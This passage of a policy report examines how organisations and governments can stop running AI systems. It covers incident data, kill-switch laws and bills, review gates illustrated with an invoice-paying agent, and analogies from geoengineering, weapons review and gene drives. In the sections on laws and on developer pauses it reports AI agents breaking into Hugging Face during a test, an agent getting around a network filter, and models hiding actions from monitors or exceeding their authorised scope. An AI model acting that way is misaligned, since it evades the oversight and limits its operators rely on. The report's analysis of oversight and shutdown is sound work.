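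The finding that stops are rare holds up fairly well despite these doubts. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, about 83% had no stop. The split between authority and technology is less certain, because Perez told the models to count deepfakes and similar content as a gap in authority. He reports that reversing 78 cases settled by that rule would cut the overall share missing authority from 80% to 68%. But the models also applied the rule themselves in many other cases, so a different definition could change the result much more.

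The database is also a poor guide to how often off switches fail. It contains only reported incidents, and a supervisor who halts an agent before it does damage is unlikely to make the news. Public harms such as deepfakes are more likely to appear than faults inside a company, and half the incidents date from 2024 or later. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop, so the 80% includes events that were over before anyone could react.

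The evidence is thinnest for agents. Somebody or something stopped 32% of the systems Perez classed as agentic and 18% of the others, though the models often disagreed about which systems were agentic. In 30 of the 35 agentic incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technology. Most of those involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents like the one that pays the firm's invoices.

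## What laws and governments require

Laws could provide the missing authority and require companies to build the missing technology, but few do either. Laws on stopping AI contain three kinds of rules. A capability duty requires a company to be able to stop a system, even if it never has to. A stopping duty requires the company to stop the system in certain circumstances, such as after a serious accident. A public power lets an official order a stop.

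An organisation meets a capability duty through design, before launch. To meet a stopping duty, it needs someone watching for the event that triggers the duty. If officials have the power to order a stop, the organisation needs someone ready to receive the order and carry it out.

Perez looked for all three in forty instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding ones in seven:

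| Law | Duty to be able to stop | Duty to stop | Public power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, for high-risk systems | When a provider suspects a breach or a deployer suspects a risk | Withdrawal or recall |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | No, only a possible recommendation | When an agency asks | Any central agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
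| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | No | No | An order to end a violation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | No | After a serious incident | Suspension or recall |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | No | When a provider finds illegal content | Suspension of the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Only advance security requirements for ending a service | When a provider finds a major security threat | An order to stop the service |
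| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | No | When a licensee disables the labelling of AI content | No, though officials can sue to enforce the duty |

The count of seven out of forty understates how common stopping rules are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international documents, technical standards or company policies, most of which have no legal force. Of the other fifteen, seven contain a binding stop. Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe. An organisation's lawyer therefore has to check the rules for its industry as well as the laws on AI.

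### The European Union's AI Act

Of the seven, only the AI Act clearly requires a working off switch in advance. Article 14(4)(e) covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The person overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. A "similar procedure" could be revoking a credential and holding a queue.

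This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use. An organisation that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it can become the provider and take on the duty. The original developer must then cooperate and give it reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that these obligations are meant for certifying the system, not stopping it. Before approving such a modification, reviewers should ask whether the organisation could still stop the system without the developer's help.

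Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor the system against the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow those instructions, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay.

Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find risks. This is a real weakness, but a deployer can reduce it by collecting its own evidence, as the payment firm does with the bank's records.

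Neither article applies yet. Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act's public powers can remove a bad product from the market, but they work more slowly than a stop button and would not help with an agent that sends out $200,000 in five minutes. A national regulator that finds a system dangerous can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, and "recall" includes disabling a system already in use. If a system breaks the rules, the regulator can give the company up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses,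 the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No official can order anyone to use the stop button in Article 14.

### South Korea, Vietnam, China and countries without a law

South Korea comes closer to an emergency power. Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

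Yet the same article only allows the science minister to recommend that companies adopt an emergency shutdown. A company could therefore receive a binding request to use a control that nobody had required it to build, and might cite the lack of that control as good cause for refusing. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency because it is spread across the central government, with no particular body in charge. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fix this. It requires companies to manage risks and lets the minister order them to end a violation, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision on research funding.

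Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more fully than any other national law Perez examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall when necessary. For systems that were running before the law took effect, the authorities can ask for a suspension if they judge that the system risks causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

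The Chinese rules are mainly about controlling information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. Under the 2026 measures on human-like AI services, in force since July, a provider that finds a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. The record-keeping requirement is unusual, since most of the laws do not cover what a company must preserve when it stops a system.

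Perez lists the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and India among the countries that had no binding AI statute in July 2026. Industry rules may still require a British company to be able to stop some of its software, as they do for trading firms.

### American laws and voluntary commitments

No US federal law assigns the power to stop a running AI system. The government relied on export controls for its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. An executive order signed that month invites developers to let the government try a powerful model first, for a period of up to 30 days, before any other trusted partner receives it. Developers can decline, and nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

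State laws mostly require companies to report or disclose information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring or controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it the power to stop the model.

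The one binding stop in an American AI law serves only to enforce the labelling of AI-generated content. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a provider that learns a customer has disabled this labelling must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. The customer must then stop using the system, but other customers can keep using it.

Much of the remaining guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for organisations to have mechanisms "in place and applied" to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems that do not perform as intended. An organisation can nominally meet this item by doing very little, because the framework does not set a response time or define a safe state.

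In its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft asks developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version or turn off a feature, and how long each change would take to reach every copy. A review body could usefully ask for the same figures. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mainly commit the companies to delaying or withholding development or release. Perez finds no commitment in these frameworks to being able to stop a model already in use.

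On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no provision for halting an AI system. It may still help indirectly if the companies follow it, because an auditor could discover that a company has no way to stop a model.

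### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would give the government power to intervene. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to an endorsement on Lieu's website, no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

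The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text Lieu published, would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that operate such a system or a product containing one, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

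The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident", which means one of the following outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
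- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After an order, the company must preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government then checks this, for instance through an audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

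The procedure is better than the one the government used in June 2026, because it requires a report to Congress on the reasons for the order and lets the company go to court. The definition of an incident is less satisfactory, because although it sensibly lets the Secretary act before anyone is hurt, its loss-of-control clause, read literally, covers even trivial misbehaviour. The main protection against overuse is that an order must be proportionate. The exception for testing could also cause disputes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and lawyers could argue over whether an attack on a real company still counts as part of a test.

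The Secretary could not order a stop just because an incident seemed likely. But the bill tells the department to consider requiring companies to prepare milder responses to a credible risk, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving the work to a backup. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could cause economic harm if officials ordered it too readily or without clear standards.

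Most organisations that only use AI would fall outside the bill. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith says few companies will reach the $500 million threshold. But the department would have to revise the definitions every year, so a company could become covered later without a new law.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and the developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. This avoids the danger of officials abusing the switch, but would not help if the developer refused to act.

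On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul thought an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. Paul's concern is reasonable, since a program that only analyses prescriptions may need only an ordinary way to close it. A narrower definition would address his concern better than dropping the requirement. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

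The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the problems of an ordinary organisation. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 15 September. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, NIST would write national standards for finding, monitoring and controlling the agents on a network and verifying who built them. Gottheimer wants organisations to be able to cut off an agent's access as soon as something looks wrong. Standards alone would not oblige anyone to do this, but they could give reviewers, customers and insurers a common benchmark.

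WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that would give the government a stronger power. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the House in July with four cosponsors. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before an incident, but would have to justify a prediction, which a company could dispute much more easily than an incident that had already happened.

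None of these bills seems close to passing. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. The AI Kill Switch Act had at least eleven cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, but PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, recorded no roll-call votes. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as proposals. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

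In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The shutdown had to cover the training of a model, the model itself and every version of it that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to write down in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. On 18 September 2026, he issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch.

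Unlike most of the broader laws, the PAUSE Act, another failed California bill, specified what would trigger a stop, what had to stop and who could end it. If a chatbot user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to silence the chatbot until a human moderator had reviewed the message and decided what to do.

### What the laws leave out

More importantly, Perez finds that even the binding rules are incomplete. No law in force provides for stopping an agent at several intervention levels together, and none covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover these either, and it does not set an order for its four actions.

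The laws also tend to specify who must inform whom. Under the EU Act, the deployer must inform the provider and the regulator, and the provider must inform its distributors and other customers. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The American bill's requirements for confirmation and an audit would be a clear improvement.

In most cases, the company decides whether there are grounds for a stop and holds most of the evidence. Perez found only two triggers based on danger that do not rely on the company's own judgement: imminent harm in South Korea, and serious harm from older systems in Vietnam. Ordinary people have little influence. In the EU, someone can complain to a regulator about a system that breaks the rules, but the regulator only has to take the complaint into account. The laws also contain almost nothing about when a stopped system may run again.

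An organisation can fill most of these gaps for itself without waiting for a legislature.

### What a review body should be able to show

The applicable duties depend on the country and on whether the organisation builds a system or only uses it. An organisation subject to the strictest enacted rules should have this evidence ready, even where the law does not ask for a particular document:

| Evidence | Enacted duty behind it |
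|---|---|
| A demonstration that the person overseeing the system can halt it, with a written definition of its safe state | EU, Article 14(4)(e), from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| A monitoring log, and the name of the person who will suspend use if a risk appears | EU, Article 26(5), from the same dates |
| A contact who can act on an official's request at any hour | South Korea, Article 60(3) of the Informatization Act |
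| A procedure for suspending the system after a serious incident and notifying the authorities | Vietnam, Article 12 |
| Records that survive the stop | China, Article 24 of the 2026 measures |

Many organisations could not provide the demonstration. In a July 2026 survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said they had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in finding a gap, but even half the reported figure would be worrying.

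The review body should list separately what the proposals would add, so that nobody mistakes a bill for existing law. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a large developer would need to demonstrate each of the four actions, preserve the model and its data, notify users, confirm the stop and report an incident within 15 days. SB 1047 would have required written conditions for a shutdown and an assessment of what the shutdown might disrupt. Most of this is good practice even for an organisation that no such law will cover.

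The payment firm would probably owe none of these duties under the EU Act or the American bill. Paying invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the firm neither sells its agent nor earns revenue from it. But an order against its model provider could stop the agent. The bill would require notice to users only as far as practicable, so the firm can ask for prompt notice in its contract with the provider. TechTarget reports that some companies already write terms resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI vendors.

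## The stages of review from design to wide use

A review body also has to decide when to ask for evidence. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge on the problem with choosing a single date. Early on, people can still change a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". A series of review gates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At each gate, the organisation uses what it has learned so far to decide whether to commit a little more.

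### Five gates

Each gate comes before the activity in the first column:

| Gate | Question | Evidence | Where the off switch sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: before anyone builds the system | Should we build this, and could we stop it? | The hazards, the permissions requested, the time budget and a plan for the stop | In the plan, at a named intervention level |
| Closed test: before the system first runs | Can it reach anything outside the test? | Artificial data, no live credentials, and a failed attempt by an outsider to get out | At the edge of the test environment, in the hands of someone outside the project |
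| Limited pilot: before it touches real work | Could we bear the worst plausible failure? | Test results with planted faults, a timed stop, a safe state and a fallback | At the live credential or process, with tight limits on scope |
| Wide use: before the limits come off | Does the stop still work at full scale, and can the work go on without the system? | Pilot records, the fallback's capacity and a budget for running the system | At the narrowest level that halts the harm, with an independent backup |
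| Material change: before the change takes effect | Is this still the system we approved? | A description of the change and fresh tests of whatever it affects | In the same place, tested again, with the previous version ready to restore |

At each gate, the body can pass the system, pass it with conditions, hold it or end it. If it holds the system, it should name the missing evidence and set a date for looking at it, because an indefinite hold ends a project without anyone having to give a reason. Ending a project at the design gate wastes a few weeks of work. At the last gate, it may mean refusing the change and keeping the approved version, or withdrawing a system people already depend on.

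Legara and colleagues suggest choosing between these decisions according to the gaps a review finds. Some gaps, such as having no legal basis for sharing the data, block deployment. Others limit its scope, and others need only monitoring. In the school system they describe, reviewers kept the speech-analysis tool in a limited pilot. Before going further, the project had to compare the tool with existing screening, restrict who could see a child's risk score and set up a route for referring children to qualified staff. They also warn that a system can work on project money and then fail because nobody has budgeted for its maintenance, which is why the wide-use gate requires a running budget.

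A closed test needs review because even a test can cause harm, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Review is easiest to neglect at this stage, since a test seems harmless by definition.

### The payment agent at each gate

| Gate | What the body learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The finance department wants the agent to pay invoices and change suppliers' bank details | Pass with conditions: no power over bank details, a separate credential and a 15-minute hold on payments |
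| Closed test | The test copy still has a working login to the bank | Hold until an engineer removes the login, then pass |
| Limited pilot | In the closed test, revoking the agent's credential left the queue running | Hold until the stop freezes the queue too, then pass for 20 working days at two payments a minute, none above $2,000 |
| Wide use | The pilot had no serious fault, and the clerks can pay urgent invoices by hand | Pass with conditions: 20 payments a minute, a person's approval above $10,000 and a new review after a year |
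| Material change | A clerk is on leave, and the department asks again to let the agent change bank details | End the request and keep the approved version running |

A month-long pilot can pass without a serious ledger fault even if such faults occur on about one working day in seven. If a fault has the same chance, *p*, of occurring on any working day, the chance of 20 working days without one is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 14%. The pilot does show how staff, suppliers and the bank behave around the agent, which a closed test cannot. But the body should plant faults during the pilot instead of waiting for them, and it should not treat a clean pilot as a reason to remove the off switch.

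### The SPICE balloon test

British research funders tried a gate of this kind on a project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), which studied whether reflective particles could cool the planet. Most of the project was laboratory work and computer modelling, but it also included plans for an outdoor test in which a tethered balloon would lift a hose one kilometre above a field in Norfolk to spray about 150 litres of water. The team wanted to learn how the balloon and hose moved so it could improve its models of a version 20 kilometres high.

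Parkhill and Pidgeon, who studied public views of the project, report that the funders held back the money for this test on the advice of the project's peer reviewers. To release the money, the team had to satisfy an independent panel on five criteria:

1. The team had identified the risks, could manage them and had shown that they were acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
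3. The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. It had described possible applications and their effects, and would keep these under review.
5. It had a way to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those applications.

The panel met in June 2011 and was satisfied on safety and regulation, but wanted more work on the other three criteria. In September, shortly after the team announced the test, the funders postponed it. More than fifty organisations had signed a petition against the test, partly because they feared that geoengineering would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions.

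The team then interviewed 29 campaigners, scientists and others, and held a workshop. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013) reflect on their own project in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*. They report broad agreement that the test posed no direct environmental risk but was still contentious. University ethics committees had approved the test, but one participant told the team that "the purpose was the problem". The interviewers chose people with critical but constructive views, so the results do not represent public opinion. In separate discussions with members of the public, almost everyone was willing to let the test go ahead, though very few were comfortable with the technology it might lead to.

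The team called off the test in May 2012. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, gave three reasons in *Testbed news* (2012). No international agreement governed such work. A patent application for the delivery technology predated the SPICE proposal, and the team learned its details only a year into the project. Resolving these matters would also delay the results until they were too late to help the modelling. His colleague Hugh Hunt put more weight on the delay. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, he complained that the funders had taken a very long time to give permission and that the team had "had enough of waiting".

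The gate had real force because the team did not have the money to go ahead without approval. It is harder to judge whether the gate produced the right decision. Holding back a harmless test deprived the team of useful engineering data, and critics of review bodies could fairly cite SPICE as a case where a delay became a cancellation. On the other hand, a body that considered only the physical effects of the water would have missed what people objected to. The five criteria also did not reveal the patent, so an organisation should ask at the design gate who stands to profit from the project.

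SPICE attracted scrutiny partly because its researchers said openly that it was about geoengineering. Stilgoe and colleagues compare it with E-PEACE, an outdoor cloud-formation experiment from about the same time that was relevant to geoengineering but did not use the label and drew less attention. The pattern seems to have continued. According to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, visible experiments have met strong opposition and some have been cancelled, while similar work advances in less visible settings. The decision at each review gate should therefore depend on what a system can do, because a sponsor can change what it is called.

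### Two reviews for a new weapon

The oldest of these reviews concerns new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own regulations.

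These legal reviews are narrow. *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, 2014) explains that US reviewers examine a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and leave wider ethical questions aside. The protocol does not specify when during a weapon's development the review must happen, and in 2013 the book's committee knew of no written American guidance that did. The committee noted that reviewers need a specific weapon to examine, so the review comes after the research. By then an organisation has usually spent a lot of money and has reasons to want a favourable answer.

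For autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense adds an earlier review. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. At the first review, officials consider whether the design would let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and whether the weapon would finish its task within the intended time and area or, failing that, stop or request operator input. At the second, they examine operator training, the controls for switching functions on and off, and evidence from realistic tests.

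Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, where a person would often be too slow to approve each shot. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process but no major new limits.

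The 2023 version may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and the deadline fell in early September, so anyone copying the procedure should check for a later edition.

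The Pentagon publishes no tally of the autonomous weapons its senior officials have approved, changed or refused, and governments generally keep their Article 36 reviews confidential. The best testimony comes from W. Hays Parks, a military lawyer who carried out many American reviews. He called the process successful, said that managers often asked for advice early, and knew of no delay except where they had supplied too little information. But he was judging a process he had helped to run, and the lack of other delays could mean either that the reviews were efficient or that reviewers rarely objected. The two approvals are a useful model for an organisation's review gates, but outsiders cannot tell how often they change a decision.

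A weapon's use can also change after it passes review. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas in current practice a person starts the action. A legal review that assumed current practice would no longer describe how the weapon works after such a change, even if its code stayed the same.

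### Releases that nobody can recall

The gates so far rely on someone being able to end a pilot, which may not be possible with a gene drive. An ordinary gene passes to about half an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, even if it harms them. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, either by making them unable to transmit the parasite or by reducing their numbers.

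In the simplest model, with perfect copying, random mating and no harm to the animal's survival or reproduction, the share of gene copies without the drive is squared each generation. If the drive starts in 1% of copies, the share without it falls from 0.99 to 0.99², then to 0.99⁴. The drive reaches 28% after five generations and more than 99% after nine. Real drives are less efficient, and resistance can evolve. Even so, in 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues in London reported that a drive had wiped out two caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations.

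A small trial of a gene drive designed to spread by itself might become wide use without any further decision. The World Health Organization's guidance sets out four phases for modified mosquitoes, from the laboratory through confined trials and staged open releases to monitoring after deployment. With a self-spreading drive, a cage or a stretch of sea separates a confined trial from an open release. Developers can first learn from insects that carry no drive and whose modification should die out. The research group Target Malaria released such mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in 2019. In August 2025, after a further release, the government ordered the group to stop its work there. The order could still be effective because the insects carried no drive.

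Geneticists have proposed several ways to halt or reverse a drive:

| Method | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting drive | A second drive replaces the first | James DiCarlo and colleagues did this in laboratory yeast in 2015 |
| Neutralising element | An inserted sequence disables or deletes the drive | Xiang-Ru Xu and colleagues tested two versions in caged fruit flies in 2020 |
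| Anti-drive mosquito | Released mosquitoes make a protein that blocks the drive's cutting enzyme | Chrysanthi Taxiarchi and colleagues prevented a caged population from collapsing in 2021 |
| Daisy-chain drive | The drive depends on a chain of parts that disappear over generations, so it should die out | Mostly mathematical models |

None of this shows that a countermeasure would work across a continent. In 2017 Michael Vella and colleagues modelled several ways to counter a gene drive and found that the drive and the countermeasure could persist together, sometimes rising and falling in cycles. A drive that overwrites the first one also leaves engineered DNA in the population, and no genetic countermeasure would automatically restore a species that had depended on the missing insects.

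The last review before an irreversible release has to serve as the off switch. Before approving a gene drive, the review body needs evidence of containment and of a countermeasure that has worked in the same species. If the drive can cross borders, the body also needs the agreement of neighbouring countries. A promise to monitor the results and stop if something goes wrong is not enough. If the evidence cannot be obtained without the release itself, the default should be to hold the release or use a design that dies out. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, raises the same problem, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

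### How AI developers' safety frameworks work as gates

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that work partly like gates. They list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and set levels at which stronger safeguards must be in place. The versions differ in who decides and in what brings a model back for review:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
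| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| What triggers review | New models and periodic Risk Reports | A new or changed system that might reach a dangerous level | Regular tests that suggest a model is nearing a critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
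| A model already running | Risk Reports include models in use | A significant change in how people can use it triggers a new review | The company updates its safety case and safeguards after release |

In all three companies, insiders make the final decision. Perez found that the frameworks do not commit the companies to being able to halt a model in use, so a running model can go back for review even if no one has established that the company could withdraw it within an hour.

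Anthropic once had the clearest commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But companies are also most tempted to lower their standards when competition is close, so the gate becomes weakest when people most need it. Under a related clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

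OpenAI nevertheless held back its work several times in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began a limited release of a version that refused advanced cyber requests, which in terms of the five gates was a pass with conditions.

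On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause, covering other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause extended to models already running inside the company. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

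These holds show that a large developer can stop valuable work when it chooses to. They are weaker evidence that its review gates work, because several came after agents had already got out, and the company itself decided when to pause and when the reasons for pausing no longer applied. Some people have proposed slowing the whole industry. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of AI companies called for an international ability to pace the development of automated AI research. Perez points out that such proposals address how fast developers build new systems but do not settle how to stop one already in operation.

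### Software that changes every week

Engineers may object that review gates suit hardware better than software. The design of a bridge or a missile stays fixed for years, while a software team may release an update every week. If the review body took its full ten working days over each update, updates would arrive twice as fast as it could review them. Teams would then combine their changes into large, risky releases or stop reporting changes to the body.

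The objection applies to reviews after every release, but organisations can instead review a technology when its risk changes. The Pentagon has adopted a version of this rule for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo signed on 28 September 2026 forbids the armed services to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, and officials can give interim approvals if tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November.

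According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo requires a signed explanation for every refusal and requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay. These rules are reasonable when drones are threatening a base. An ordinary firm could usefully copy them, but it should require written reasons for approvals too, because requiring reasons only for refusals would make approval the easier choice.

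For the payment agent, the review body could treat any of these as a material change:

- a new permission, tool or connected service;
- a higher limit on the speed or size of payments;
- a new model, or a new version of the old one;
- a new purpose or group of users;
- any alteration to the off switch, the payment queue or the logs;
- the loss of staff or software on which the fallback depends.

Correcting the wording of a supplier's receipt would need only the team's normal tests and an entry in the record. A new model would go back to the closed test and then run at pilot limits for a few days. The body can let one reviewer handle simple cases, as long as that person does not work for the finance department.

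Someone still has to sort the changes, and a dangerous one can look routine. Knight Capital's disastrous installation in 2012 updated software the firm already used and gave it no new permission to trade. A list that covered only permissions and capability would have missed it. It is better to check whether an update touches code that safety depends on. Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 take a similar approach. They require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function, and teams must record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

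Small changes can also add up. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. The payment firm can set a similar limit by making every approval expire after a year, regardless of what has changed.

A model's capabilities are harder to track than its permissions, because a new model may have abilities that its supplier has not found, and the supplier may update it without the firm noticing. The firm should ask for a fixed version and notice of any replacement. If the supplier will not agree, staff can run the same set of test invoices, some of them forged, every morning before giving the agent its payment credential. If the results change noticeably, the agent stays off until a reviewer has looked at them.

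## Testing the off switch and checking that the review works

The payment firm has a written rule that the supervisor on duty can stop the agent, but a rule can be clear even when the switch no longer works. A Mondaq article on AI governance distinguishes three things that people call a "control": the statement of what should happen, the mechanism that makes it happen, and the evidence that the mechanism worked.

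| | At the payment firm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated control | The approval says that the supervisor can stop all payments | Whether the supervisor has the means |
| Operating control | A supervisor on duty has a working login, sees the bank's confirmations and can freeze the queue | Whether it still works after months without use |
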